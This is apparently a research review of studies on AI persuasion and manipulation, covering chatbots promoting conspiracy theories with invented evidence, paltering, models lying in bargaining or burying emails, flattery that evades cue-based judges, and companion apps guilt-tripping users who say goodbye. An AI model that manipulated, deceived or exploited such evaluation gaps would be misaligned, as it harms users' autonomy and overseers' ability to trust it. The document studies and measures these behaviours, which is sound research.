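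Many of those claims were wrong. A model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points, and 29.7% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

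The falsehoods may be a by-product of packing a conversation with claims, not the reason it persuades. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the usual information prompt. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims.

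### Voters, advertisements and the ranking of models

The voter study found smaller effects on opinions that people usually hold more firmly. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the researchers recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 election and instructed the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based. Bailey and Torres (2025) report that about six minutes with the pro-Kamala Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by just over two points, and shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

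The published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* concern an earlier draft. In them, one referee questioned whether a shift of two or three points could support claims about election outcomes. Another asked how many people had crossed the midpoint of the scale, since someone who moves from 100 to 98 will probably vote the same way. The first referee also suspected that people willing to chat with a bot for several minutes are more open to new arguments than voters in a real campaign.

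The comparison with advertisements was indirect, because the figures for advertisements came from older experiments with different participants. Chen and colleagues tested chatbots and advertising in the same experiment. Chatbots raised the share of people who supported making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5 points. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas a typical conversation ran to seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show that chatbots would persuade more people than a video in the same amount of time.

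In a second experiment, in November 2025, the chatbots argued against each participant's view on that issue or on raising the federal minimum wage. The table shows how many percentage points the chatbots moved the share of supporters in the intended direction.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
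| Gemini 3 (Google) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Averaged over both prompts, Claude ranked first and Grok last, and Chen and colleagues describe this ranking as stable. But GPT-5 ranked first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. The standard errors run from about 2 to 5 points, so the exact order is uncertain under either prompt. Even so, an information prompt of the kind that worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues nearly halved GPT-5's effect.

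The transcripts suggest a reason. According to an AI judge, GPT-5 with the plain prompt was unusually likely to urge people to act, for example by calling their representative. Urging action was associated with larger changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers was not. These tactics were not randomly assigned, though, so the chatbots may have urged action mainly on people who were already changing their minds.

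Findings also differ on whether conversation is more persuasive than a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues found it 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interaction nor tailoring a message to its reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

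### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Most political issues have no correct answer, so these studies can't show whether a model is as persuasive when it argues for something false as when it argues for something true. Costello and colleagues could test this using conspiracy theories, because a fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories their participants named as false. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked to a model that argued either for or against the theory they had named.

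In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards trained away. In the second, they used the standard version, with a prompt that allowed it to invent evidence. The safeguards made little difference. The standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points. When it argued against the theory, it lowered belief by 12.9 points. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against them. However, after a second conversation in which a model corrected the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

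In the third experiment, the researchers removed the permission to invent evidence and told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points.

This happened in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not. Often it started setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did promote the theory, the effect was only 64% as large as before. That remaining effect came largely from true statements that the model selected or stripped of context so that they pointed to a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and an evaluator who checks only individual claims will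 miss it.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers again allowed the models to invent claims, and compared four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. When GPT-5.2 was told to promote the theory, belief fell by 14.0 points. It followed that instruction in 21% of conversations, explicitly refused in 16%, and argued against the theory in 62%. False claims made up 3.6% of its claims, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. So a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions, but the other three developers' safeguards did not have this effect.

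### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion matters more if people act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the first experiment, people the models tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about a neutral topic. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

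The conditions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, the prompt to give information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at producing signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best prompt for signatures, which let the model combine all the strategies, raised signing by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

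Across conditions, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. These correlations are based on only 15 and 8 conditions. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, so the true relationship could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive. Researchers therefore can't assume that the prompt or model that changes opinions most will also change actions most.

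Costello and colleagues found a similar gap. They asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they were to share it. Conversations in which Claude, Grok or Gemini promoted the theory made people only slightly more willing to share posts supporting it, while conversations arguing against it cut that willingness by 23.9 percentage points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately find plausible.

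*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with a firm of professional canvassers at persuading people to give to charity. The researchers told the model to use a single strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because earlier research had found such information effective for political action. They conclude that AI's advantage over human persuaders extends to real behaviour.

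### A lower bound on capability

Let E(π) be a model's average effect under a set-up π, meaning a particular prompt, further training and supporting software. The model's capability is its effect under the best possible set-up:

C = max E(π), taken over all set-ups π.

An experiment tests only a few set-ups, so apart from chance errors its result cannot exceed C, but C may be much higher. In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the result rose with more effort. The plain prompt produced 8.3 points, the information prompt 10.6, and the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training 15.9. Even 15.9 isn't the limit, because their software chose only between replies to the same prompt, and they expect choosing across prompts to work better.

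The bound could fail if participants reported changes that had not happened, perhaps because they guessed what the researchers wanted. Costello and colleagues think this is unlikely. They cite evidence that such guessing has little effect in online experiments, and point out that guessing should have raised willingness to share conspiracy posts as much as it raised belief. Signatures on real petitions are also harder to explain this way, although some people may have signed to please the researchers.

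The bound also applies only to people who have already agreed to talk. A campaign using a chatbot has to find such people first, which Hackenburg and colleagues call a critical bottleneck. If only one person in 50 stays for a conversation that moves them by 10 points, the average shift among everyone the campaign contacts is 0.2 points.

The measured effect may be far too high for ordinary use, because the chatbot is instructed to argue in every conversation and paid participants rate their opinions minutes later. It is less clear whether the choice of participants makes the estimate too high or too low. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their opinions more, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less, and regular users of assistants may well also trust AI more. These experiments also don't measure the effect of consulting the same assistant for months,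 which could add up to more than the effect of any single session.

### Three inferences from a persuasion score

These results show that a model can persuade people if someone misuses it. Experimenters gave the models the kind of instructions a propagandist would give, and the models changed people's opinions and obtained signatures. A developer's safeguards are only a partial obstacle, because a propagandist can choose a model that complies or train a small open one. The amount of harm would depend on how many people the propagandist can reach and whether anyone corrects the falsehoods afterwards.

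A model that is more persuasive when instructed to persuade does not necessarily manipulate its users more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was both more persuasive and less accurate than its predecessor, but it was instructed to persuade in those conversations, so the results don't show what it tells someone who wants help with a tax form. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of four models under one prompt and the least persuasive under the other, so the two results would support opposite conclusions about how manipulative it is in everyday use, where neither prompt is present. There may still be a link, for instance if training that makes replies more appealing increases both persuasiveness and unprompted manipulation. Testing for one would require measuring both in the same models, and these studies measured only instructed persuasion.

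A model that refuses to persuade may still be unsafe in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for a conspiracy theory when given permission to invent evidence, but the earlier GPT-5 readily argued about immigration and the minimum wage. In the GPT-5 experiment, Chen and colleagues recorded only one conversation in which any model declined, and that model was Claude. Whether a model refuses therefore depends on the request. The woman with the restaurant plan asks for nothing that a model would refuse, but the model may still flatter her.

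When the experimenters told GPT-5.2 to increase belief in the theories, it instead lowered belief by 14 points, although the participants had not asked it to change their minds. By definition, this is spontaneous influence. Most people would welcome it in this case, but it means that a model can refuse an instruction to persuade and still persuade people unasked in the same conversation.

### The case for the instructed design

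Researchers who use this design can reply that they want to measure capability, both to assess misuse and to forecast what later models could do. By testing many models in the same way, Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate how much persuasiveness additional computing power would add, and they found that changes in training added more. Transcripts of today's assistants can't provide such an estimate. Given Chen and colleagues' results, researchers should also try several prompts on each new model, because a prompt that suited the last model may limit the next one's persuasiveness.

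Experiments that instruct a model to persuade cannot rule out spontaneous persuasion by ordinary assistants, because they give only a lower bound on the model's capability. A low enough upper bound would make it unnecessary to look for it, since a model that cannot persuade people when told to cannot do so spontaneously. But a tester who saw only the conversations in which GPT-5.2 was supposed to promote conspiracy theories might conclude that it could not persuade anyone, when it was persuading people of the opposite.

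Current models are already too persuasive for the argument to help. All four models in Chen and colleagues' second experiment moved opinion by more than 10 percentage points under either prompt. Capability might still set an upper limit on the effect of an ordinary conversation, if researchers had searched hard enough for the most persuasive set-up. But if that limit were 15.9 points, the average effect in ordinary use could be anywhere from zero to 15.9, and only evidence about how assistants behave when they aren't told to persuade would narrow the range.

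The argument also applies only to influence that requires persuasive skill. A model unable to change anyone's mind could still tell the woman with the restaurant plan, who already wants to invest, that the plan is sound.

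## Testing whether models given a goal choose manipulation

In a goal-only test, researchers would tell the shop's chatbot to sell the washing-machine warranty but not how to sell it. If the chatbot then falsely claims that the offer ends tonight, the claim is evidence of its propensity to manipulate when it has something to sell, because nobody told it to use a false deadline.

### How a goal-only test works

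To isolate the effect of the goal, the tester also runs the model with a prompt that asks it only to help the person decide, and computes

P(cue | goal) − P(cue | help only).

The difference is the part of the rate that the goal explains.

The result also depends on whether the model can reach the goal by fair means. If the warranty is good value, a chatbot that applies pressure has done so when an honest description might have worked. If the warranty is nearly worthless, an honest description will lose the sale, and the test shows whether the model will mislead the customer to avoid failing. Testers should report the two cases separately, because a model may behave well only in the first.

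### Cue rates in the Google DeepMind experiment

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest experiment of this kind, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person did a task in one of three domains. In public policy, they considered a proposal from their own country, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements.

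About a third of the participants talked to a model that had a position to promote and instructions to use manipulative cues. Another third talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate. The rest turned over cards that argued for one side.

The researchers looked for eight cues in the replies:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear, by exaggerating or inventing dangers
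- othering and maligning, such as unfairly blaming an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

An AI judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under the named-tactics prompt and in 8.8% under the goal-only prompt. Both figures cover only the public policy task. The judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but 57% accurate on a set chosen to be difficult, so the rates are approximate unless corrected for its errors.

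The participants barely noticed the difference. On a five-point scale, they rated the goal-only model's helpfulness at 4.25 and the named-tactics model's at 4.24.

The 8.8% rate comes from a goal-only model that was pushing a position without disclosing it, so it is not the rate of a default assistant. Pushing an undisclosed position probably raised the rate, while the model's instructions not to deceive probably lowered it. A shop that wrote its own sales prompt might well leave those instructions out.

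In a side study, the researchers tested a condition closer to a default assistant, with another language model playing the participant. In these simulated conversations, 64.5% of replies contained a cue under the named-tactics prompt, 22.3% under the goal-only prompt, and 1.9% when the model was told only to help the person reach a decision. The goal therefore accounts for about 20 of the 22.3 percentage points in the goal-only condition. The absolute figures are less reliable than this difference, because simulated participants drew out more than twice as many cues as real ones. The researchers think this is because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. The 1.9% also covers only contested policies, not the personal questions that people often bring to an assistant.

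### More cues, but often similar effects

Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change in two ways. People who initially disagreed with the model or the cards counted as having "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Everyone else counted as having "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

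| Outcome | One-sided cards | Goal only | Named tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

In public policy, the named-tactics model used cues more than three times as often as the goal-only model but changed beliefs at about the same rate. The researchers also measured two actions in each domain, such as signing a petition or risking a small cash bonus. Across beliefs and actions, they found no significant difference between the two AI conditions on nine of 12 outcomes.

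All three exceptions concern beliefs. In finance, the named-tactics model strengthened more people's existing preference than the goal-only model did. In health, it did better than the goal-only model on both belief measures. The goal-only model also strengthened fewer beliefs in health than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the supplied information. Participants in that condition found it repetitive and rated its helpfulness only 2.71 out of 5. The cards were also harder to beat in health, where they took the form of reviews from a focus group.

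The nine other results don't prove that the extra manipulation had no effect. In public policy, 40.3% of people signed a petition on the model's side after talking to the named-tactics model, 38.8% after talking to the goal-only model and 33.6% after reading the cards. The gap between the two models is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.4 to 5.5. The top of that range is slightly larger than the goal-only model's 5.2-point advantage over the cards, so a trial with 1,200 people per group is too small to rule out an effect that would matter to a campaign.

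Participants in India also differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure. But the researchers pooled the conditions for these comparisons, so the differences may reflect how readily people in each country change their minds or sign petitions in general, rather than how they respond to an AI.

### Why frequency does not predict success

Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues appeared in the conversations where people changed their minds. Beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that maligned an out-group or cast doubt on a person's surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with signing a petition or donating money.

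These are correlations, and a person's response may have prompted the cue. A model may appeal to guilt because someone has already rejected its arguments, or the appeal itself may annoy people. Randomly assigning people to replies with and without the appeal could distinguish these explanations, but the study did not do this.

The named-tactics model may also have gained so little because its appeals to fear and guilt took the place of facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompts for facts moved opinion more than prompts for moral appeals.

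In either case, a tester can't infer the effect of cues from their rate. In the earlier formula for average influence, s × r × e, halving r halves the total only if e stays the same. If a developer removes appeals to guilt that were putting people off, the model may become more persuasive. The developer might still be right to remove them, since guilt-tripping a user is objectionable even when it fails.

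### Hidden goals and the choice of pleasant tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, deliberately gave the AI a hidden goal that was bad for the user, whereas in the Google DeepMind study the model's side was not always the worse one for the participant. The 233 participants read a short scenario about a purchase or an emotional problem, with one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful option, for example, was a fitness tracker that was cheap to buy but needed a subscription that would take the user over budget. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

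A neutral agent tried to help the person. A goal-driven agent earned 100 points for steering the person to one specific harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options and none for the good one. A third agent had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the goal-driven agent, 41.5% with the tactic-equipped agent and 12.8% with the neutral agent. For purchases, the rates were 61.4%, 59.6% and 28.3%, although the paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm and that sophisticated tactics add little.

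The first half of that conclusion has more support than the second. There were only about 39 people in each combination of agent and domain, and each judged three scenarios. At that size, tactics could have raised or lowered harmful choices by a dozen percentage points without the study detecting it. Judging by the ratings, tactics may have made the agent's preferred option more attractive in the purchase scenarios and less attractive in the emotional ones.

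Besides giving the goal-driven agent a goal, the prompt told it to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and the weaknesses associated with their personality, and then to select a strategy. The experimenters supplied the personality traits. A shop's chatbot told only to sell gets much less encouragement to manipulate, so this agent falls somewhere between one given only a goal and one ordered to manipulate.

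The tactics the third agent picked from its list may be the most useful result for someone designing a goal-only test. It mostly chose pleasant ones. Pleasure induction, the researchers' term for influencing people by making them feel good, accounted for 45.8% of its replies in the emotional scenarios and 29.8% in the purchase scenarios. Guilt trips accounted for 5.1% and 2.4%. The replies that fitted no category on the list mainly reassured people and reinforced what they already thought.

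None of Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues covers charm or flattery, so a chatbot that sold a warranty by praising the customer's foresight would score zero. If other models also prefer these tactics, a judge looking for the eight cues will miss much of what models do when they have a goal and can choose how to pursue it.

People were also more suspicious of the tactic-equipped agent, at least in conversations about purchases. When the researchers asked for general comments, 28.9% of those who had talked to it mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% for the goal-driven agent and none for the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% mentioned such signs with any agent. Asking users whether they felt manipulated would therefore undercount manipulation, especially in conversations about their feelings.

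The hidden goal in this experiment was always harmful, so we can't tell from the results how much of the effect depends on the harm. A model might push people just as effectively towards something good for them. Shen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in PUPPET, a study of 1,035 people in which some hidden incentives were harmful and others prosocial.

### Whether a model has one manipulation score

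A single manipulation score for each model would help buyers compare assistants if models that manipulate more in one situation also tend to do so in others. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested whether they do, using six models in six environments and 13,590 scenarios.

| Environment | The model's task | What the researchers score |
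|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Split 100 tokens according to how much each side says it values them | Overstating its own value by more than 10% |
| Debate | Argue the false side of a factual claim | Movement in the beliefs of three AI jurors |
| Village Commons | Decide how much to pay into a shared pool | The share of its tokens it keeps back |
| Sales | Answer a scripted buyer's five questions about a product | The share of answers that are misleading or false |
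| Committee | Rate four candidates while secretly affiliated with one | Bias towards its own candidate |
| Inbox Triage | Sort a manager's email while the company wants one topic kept quiet | Burying important messages on that topic |

The researchers varied the prompt in three ways. The framing ranged from banning manipulation to explicitly permitting it, and the incentive ranged from no reward to a strong one. The difficulty depended on how far the model could succeed without manipulating anyone.

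To compare environments, they ranked the models by manipulation in each of the first five and calculated Spearman's rank correlation for every pair. For six models without ties it is

ρ = 1 − Σd²/35,

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It equals 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average over the ten pairs was 0.055. Four pairs were negative, and the model that scored highest in Debate scored lowest in Sales.

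Given these results, an overall score would depend mainly on which environments the benchmark happened to include. One model would look worst if there were more debates and best if there were more sales conversations. A shop choosing a sales assistant would do better to look at the Sales results alone than at the average.

But the average correlation of 0.055 doesn't rule out a moderate tendency to manipulate across situations, because with only six models, an average this low could occur by chance even if that tendency exists. A single rank correlation across six models has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and the highest that Zaman and colleagues found was 0.52.

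The environments also measure different things. Debate scores the model's success with the jurors, and Sales scores the honesty of its answers. In Village Commons, a model that openly keeps all its tokens gets the worst possible score without misleading anyone. In one sample transcript from Bargaining, the first agent says openly that its true value is below 10. The second, whose true value is 80, proposes that they both state 80 and split the tokens equally. The first agrees, and Zaman and colleagues still record a lie. If some scores capture selfishness, skill or cooperation, the scores may not correlate even if models do differ in how manipulative they are.

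Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios and scored them separately on six categories, including honesty, scheming and non-manipulation. They found that even the best models had gaps in particular categories. Separate scores are better than one overall number, but the non-manipulation score is still an average over the scenarios in its category. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object to this kind of averaging in measures of propensity.

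### How permission, rewards and bad products change the rate

Zaman and colleagues calculated the correlations from the framing that permits manipulation, but a test that gives models only a goal is closer to the framing that adds nothing to the game's rules. The table shows how often the models overstated their value in Bargaining under four of the five framings, averaged over different penalties for lying.

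| Model | Honesty required | Nothing added | Told to maximise its payoff | Misrepresentation allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 41% | 61% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 47% | 57% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 28% | 51% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 3% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 38% | 44% | 47% |

Four of the six models often overstated their value with no encouragement beyond the rules, and all of them stopped when the prompt required honesty. Llama almost never overstated its value until the prompt allowed it. A test that gives permission would therefore hide much of the difference between Llama and the other models. The paper's appendix lists the identifiers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 for two of the models, so the labels for those two need care.

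The most permissive prompt also doesn't always produce the highest rate of manipulation. In Inbox Triage, GPT-5.5 buried slightly more messages when the prompt asked it to handle the topic quietly, but none on balance when the prompt explicitly allowed it to hide them. Claude buried almost none under any framing. Explicit permission may make some models recognise a request that they would otherwise have gone along with.

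In Sales, promising the models 100 points per sale had almost no effect on how often they misled the buyer, but they were clearly more misleading when the product had serious defects. Someone testing the shop's chatbot should therefore include warranties that aren't worth buying, because a test with only good ones could miss the problem.

Zaman and colleagues conclude that stating an incentive in a prompt has no effect unless the reward is built into the task, as it was in Bargaining, where a penalty for lying reduced the payoff. Their results don't fully support this. The incentive in Committee was only a sentence about points, yet it changed the models' ratings considerably. In Inbox Triage, Gemini and Grok responded to a stated incentive, while the other four models hardly did. A sentence in the prompt about the shop's profits might likewise change one model's behaviour but not another's,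 so a null result from one model wouldn't show that the others are unaffected.

The targets in all six environments were other AI agents, scripts or an imaginary manager's inbox, so these rates may not carry over to conversations with people. However, in a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, AI agents deceived real people without being asked to.

### Attempts to persuade people of harmful things

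The tests described so far usually gave the model a goal that a business or a negotiator might have, and examined how the model pursued it. A tester can also make the goal itself harmful and record whether the model tries to persuade at all. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) did this with the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, and found that leading models would usually argue for harmful beliefs or illegal acts when asked.

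The test covers topics ranging from harmless ones, such as whether cake is better than pie, to recruitment for terrorism. It scores whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether anyone would be convinced. This avoids exposing people to dangerous persuasion and can catch a model that tries but argues badly. The follow-up *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that leading models almost always refused direct requests for help with a crime, but many complied when asked to persuade another person to commit it. Newer GPT and Claude models had improved by the time of the follow-up, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

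A high score on this test means that a model will follow a harmful instruction, which matters most for misuse. But a model with a low score may still use unfair methods, because the test doesn't measure how it argues for acceptable goals such as selling a warranty.

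## Auditing assistants that are asked only to help

Most people who ask an assistant for advice haven't asked it to argue for a side or sell anything. Researchers can audit how often it pressures or manipulates them anyway by sending it ordinary requests and counting a specified behaviour in its replies. The count measures the assistant's propensity for that behaviour, not the behaviour's effect on people.

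### The steps of an audit

Suppose a consumer group wants to know how often a general assistant uses guilt or false urgency when people ask about purchases. The group could proceed as follows.

1. **Sample realistic requests.** The group collects questions that people have really asked, such as whether an extended warranty is worth buying, and drops any that ask for the behaviour it wants to count.
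2. **Run the assistant as its users meet it.** This means using the product itself, or the same model with the same system prompt, memory and search tools.
3. **Continue for several turns.** An assistant may apply pressure only after the customer hesitates, so the first reply can miss it.
4. **Label the replies.** People or an AI judge mark each reply for guilt and false urgency, using written definitions and without knowing which assistant wrote it.
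5. **Validate the labels.** If an AI judge did the labelling, trained people label a random sample of the same replies, including some in which the judge found nothing.
6. **Compare with a baseline.** This could be an older version of the assistant, or the answers that a consumer adviser gives to the same questions.

The group also needs many different questions, because a hundred replies to one question about warranties reveal less about purchases in general than one reply to each of a hundred questions.

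### An audit of everyday conversations

Poungpeth and colleagues audited GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. They took the ten most upvoted advice or information posts from each of four Reddit forums, on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations of puzzling facts, and rewrote each post as a one-sentence question. A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or telling anecdotes, and ended the conversation once the user had the information they wanted. The researchers ran each of the 3,000 combinations of question, style and model once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

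An AI judge checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. When assistants were not told to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one. The most common was logical appeal, in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing (presenting the facts in a particular light), in 34.3%. The techniques used depended more on the topic than on the user's style. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall.

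For a baseline, the researchers labelled 372 of the most upvoted comments on the same Reddit posts. They found persuasive techniques in 63.4% of the comments, less often than in the models' replies. The commenters used logical appeal much less than the models did, in 22.6% of comments, but appealed more often to negative emotions and personal experience. Only the commenters used threats, and the models rarely or never used time pressure. So the commenters made more use of several of the techniques that most resemble manipulation.

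This baseline has weaknesses. A chatbot's reply is typically longer and more structured than a Reddit comment, which gives it more room for techniques. Reddit users may also upvote a comment because it is funny. The models also weren't tested in the form users normally encounter. The plain prompt told each model to generate "the next response AI would make" in a conversation, so the model was in effect writing dialogue for an AI character. A product's own system prompt might have produced different replies.

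### Why nearly every reply counted as persuasion

The rate is near 100% mainly because the list of techniques covers so much. The judge's instructions included examples about quitting smoking. Explaining that nicotine patches ease withdrawal by supplying a lower dose counts as a logical appeal, and asking a smoker what prompted them to consider quitting counts as reflective thinking. The list also includes citing evidence and offering encouragement. An assistant could avoid all of these only by giving no reasons, evidence or encouragement and asking no questions, and such an answer would rarely help anyone.

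The result therefore does not show that the models manipulated people in nearly every reply. Poungpeth and colleagues themselves caution that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive. Because every model scores almost 100%, the measure also can't be used to rank the models or to tell whether a later version has improved.

The rates of particular techniques are more informative. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, framing rose by 18.4 percentage points and logical appeal by 8.4 points, while reflective thinking fell by 17.6 points to 3.7% of replies. The models appear to have steered people towards an answer and asked them fewer questions about their thinking. A consumer group might watch for the same change in an ordinary assistant, because an assistant that stops asking customers what they need may be trying to sell them something.

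The fall in reflective thinking may be partly an artefact, though. The judge could name at most three techniques per reply, so when a reply contained more framing, the judge could leave out a question that was still there. The labels for particular techniques were also unreliable. In a validation test, only about 58% of the techniques the judge named matched the human annotations, even though a match with either of two annotators counted.

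Poungpeth and colleagues found that logical appeal and framing were the two most common techniques under both prompts, so the instruction to persuade changed how much the models used persuasion techniques more than which ones they preferred. These data support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that persuasion in studies designed to maximise it bears little resemblance to spontaneous persuasion in everyday conversations.

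### Prompts that invite the behaviour

Other audits check for a short list of objectionable behaviours. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that work against the user's intentions, such as a hidden cancel button. They wrote example prompts by hand and used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. Three AI judges then labelled one reply from each model to each prompt.

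| Behaviour | Typical prompt | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a user's text | A request to rephrase an opinion about news outlets | 79% |
| Fostering friendship to retain the user | A lonely person asks the chatbot to be a friend | 77% |
| Producing harmful content | A request for an essay in favour of starvation diets | 55% |
| Presenting itself as a person | A question about whether the chatbot is empathetic | 35% |
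| Favouring its developer's products | A question about which chatbot is best | 29% |
| Sycophancy | A user suggests that the Earth is flat | 13% |

The average over all six behaviours was 48%, but Kran and colleagues describe the prompts as adversarial, meaning written to bring out the behaviour, so this figure is not an estimate of how often the models manipulate their users. A chatbot that befriends the lonely person has done what that person asked, and a model that writes the essay on starvation diets has obeyed a harmful instruction, so neither is an example of spontaneous influence. The question about the best chatbot is a better test, because the user has not asked the model to favour its own developer.

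The highest rate in the table also depends heavily on who does the labelling. Each AI judge agreed with human annotators on only 72% to 78% of replies when labelling whether a model had changed the meaning of a text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate for this behaviour is 84% in the main results but 36% under a second set of labels in the appendix. Its rate for harmful content, where the judges agreed with people on at least 95% of replies, hardly changes (32% and 35%). The Gemini judge may also have been biased, since it found less favouritism in the replies of Gemini models than the other two judges did.

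The figures are a poor guide to what users encounter today, because developers have since replaced all 14 models and the researchers could not test them with the chatbot products' private system prompts. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models on identical prompts. Averaged over the six behaviours, rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

### Companion apps and the user's goodbye

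An audit can also focus on a single moment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, respond when a user says goodbye. Many of these apps benefit when people stay longer, because they earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising.

The researchers audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers read 200 replies per app and agreed almost completely about which were manipulative. Their categories of manipulation included making the user feel they were leaving too soon, hinting at something they would miss, and claiming to be hurt.

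| App | Replies to a goodbye that were manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The often-quoted figure of 37% is the average of five apps and leaves out Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers included as a contrast. With Flourish, the average is 31%. The paper's abstract also refers to 1,200 "real farewells", although a model played every user.

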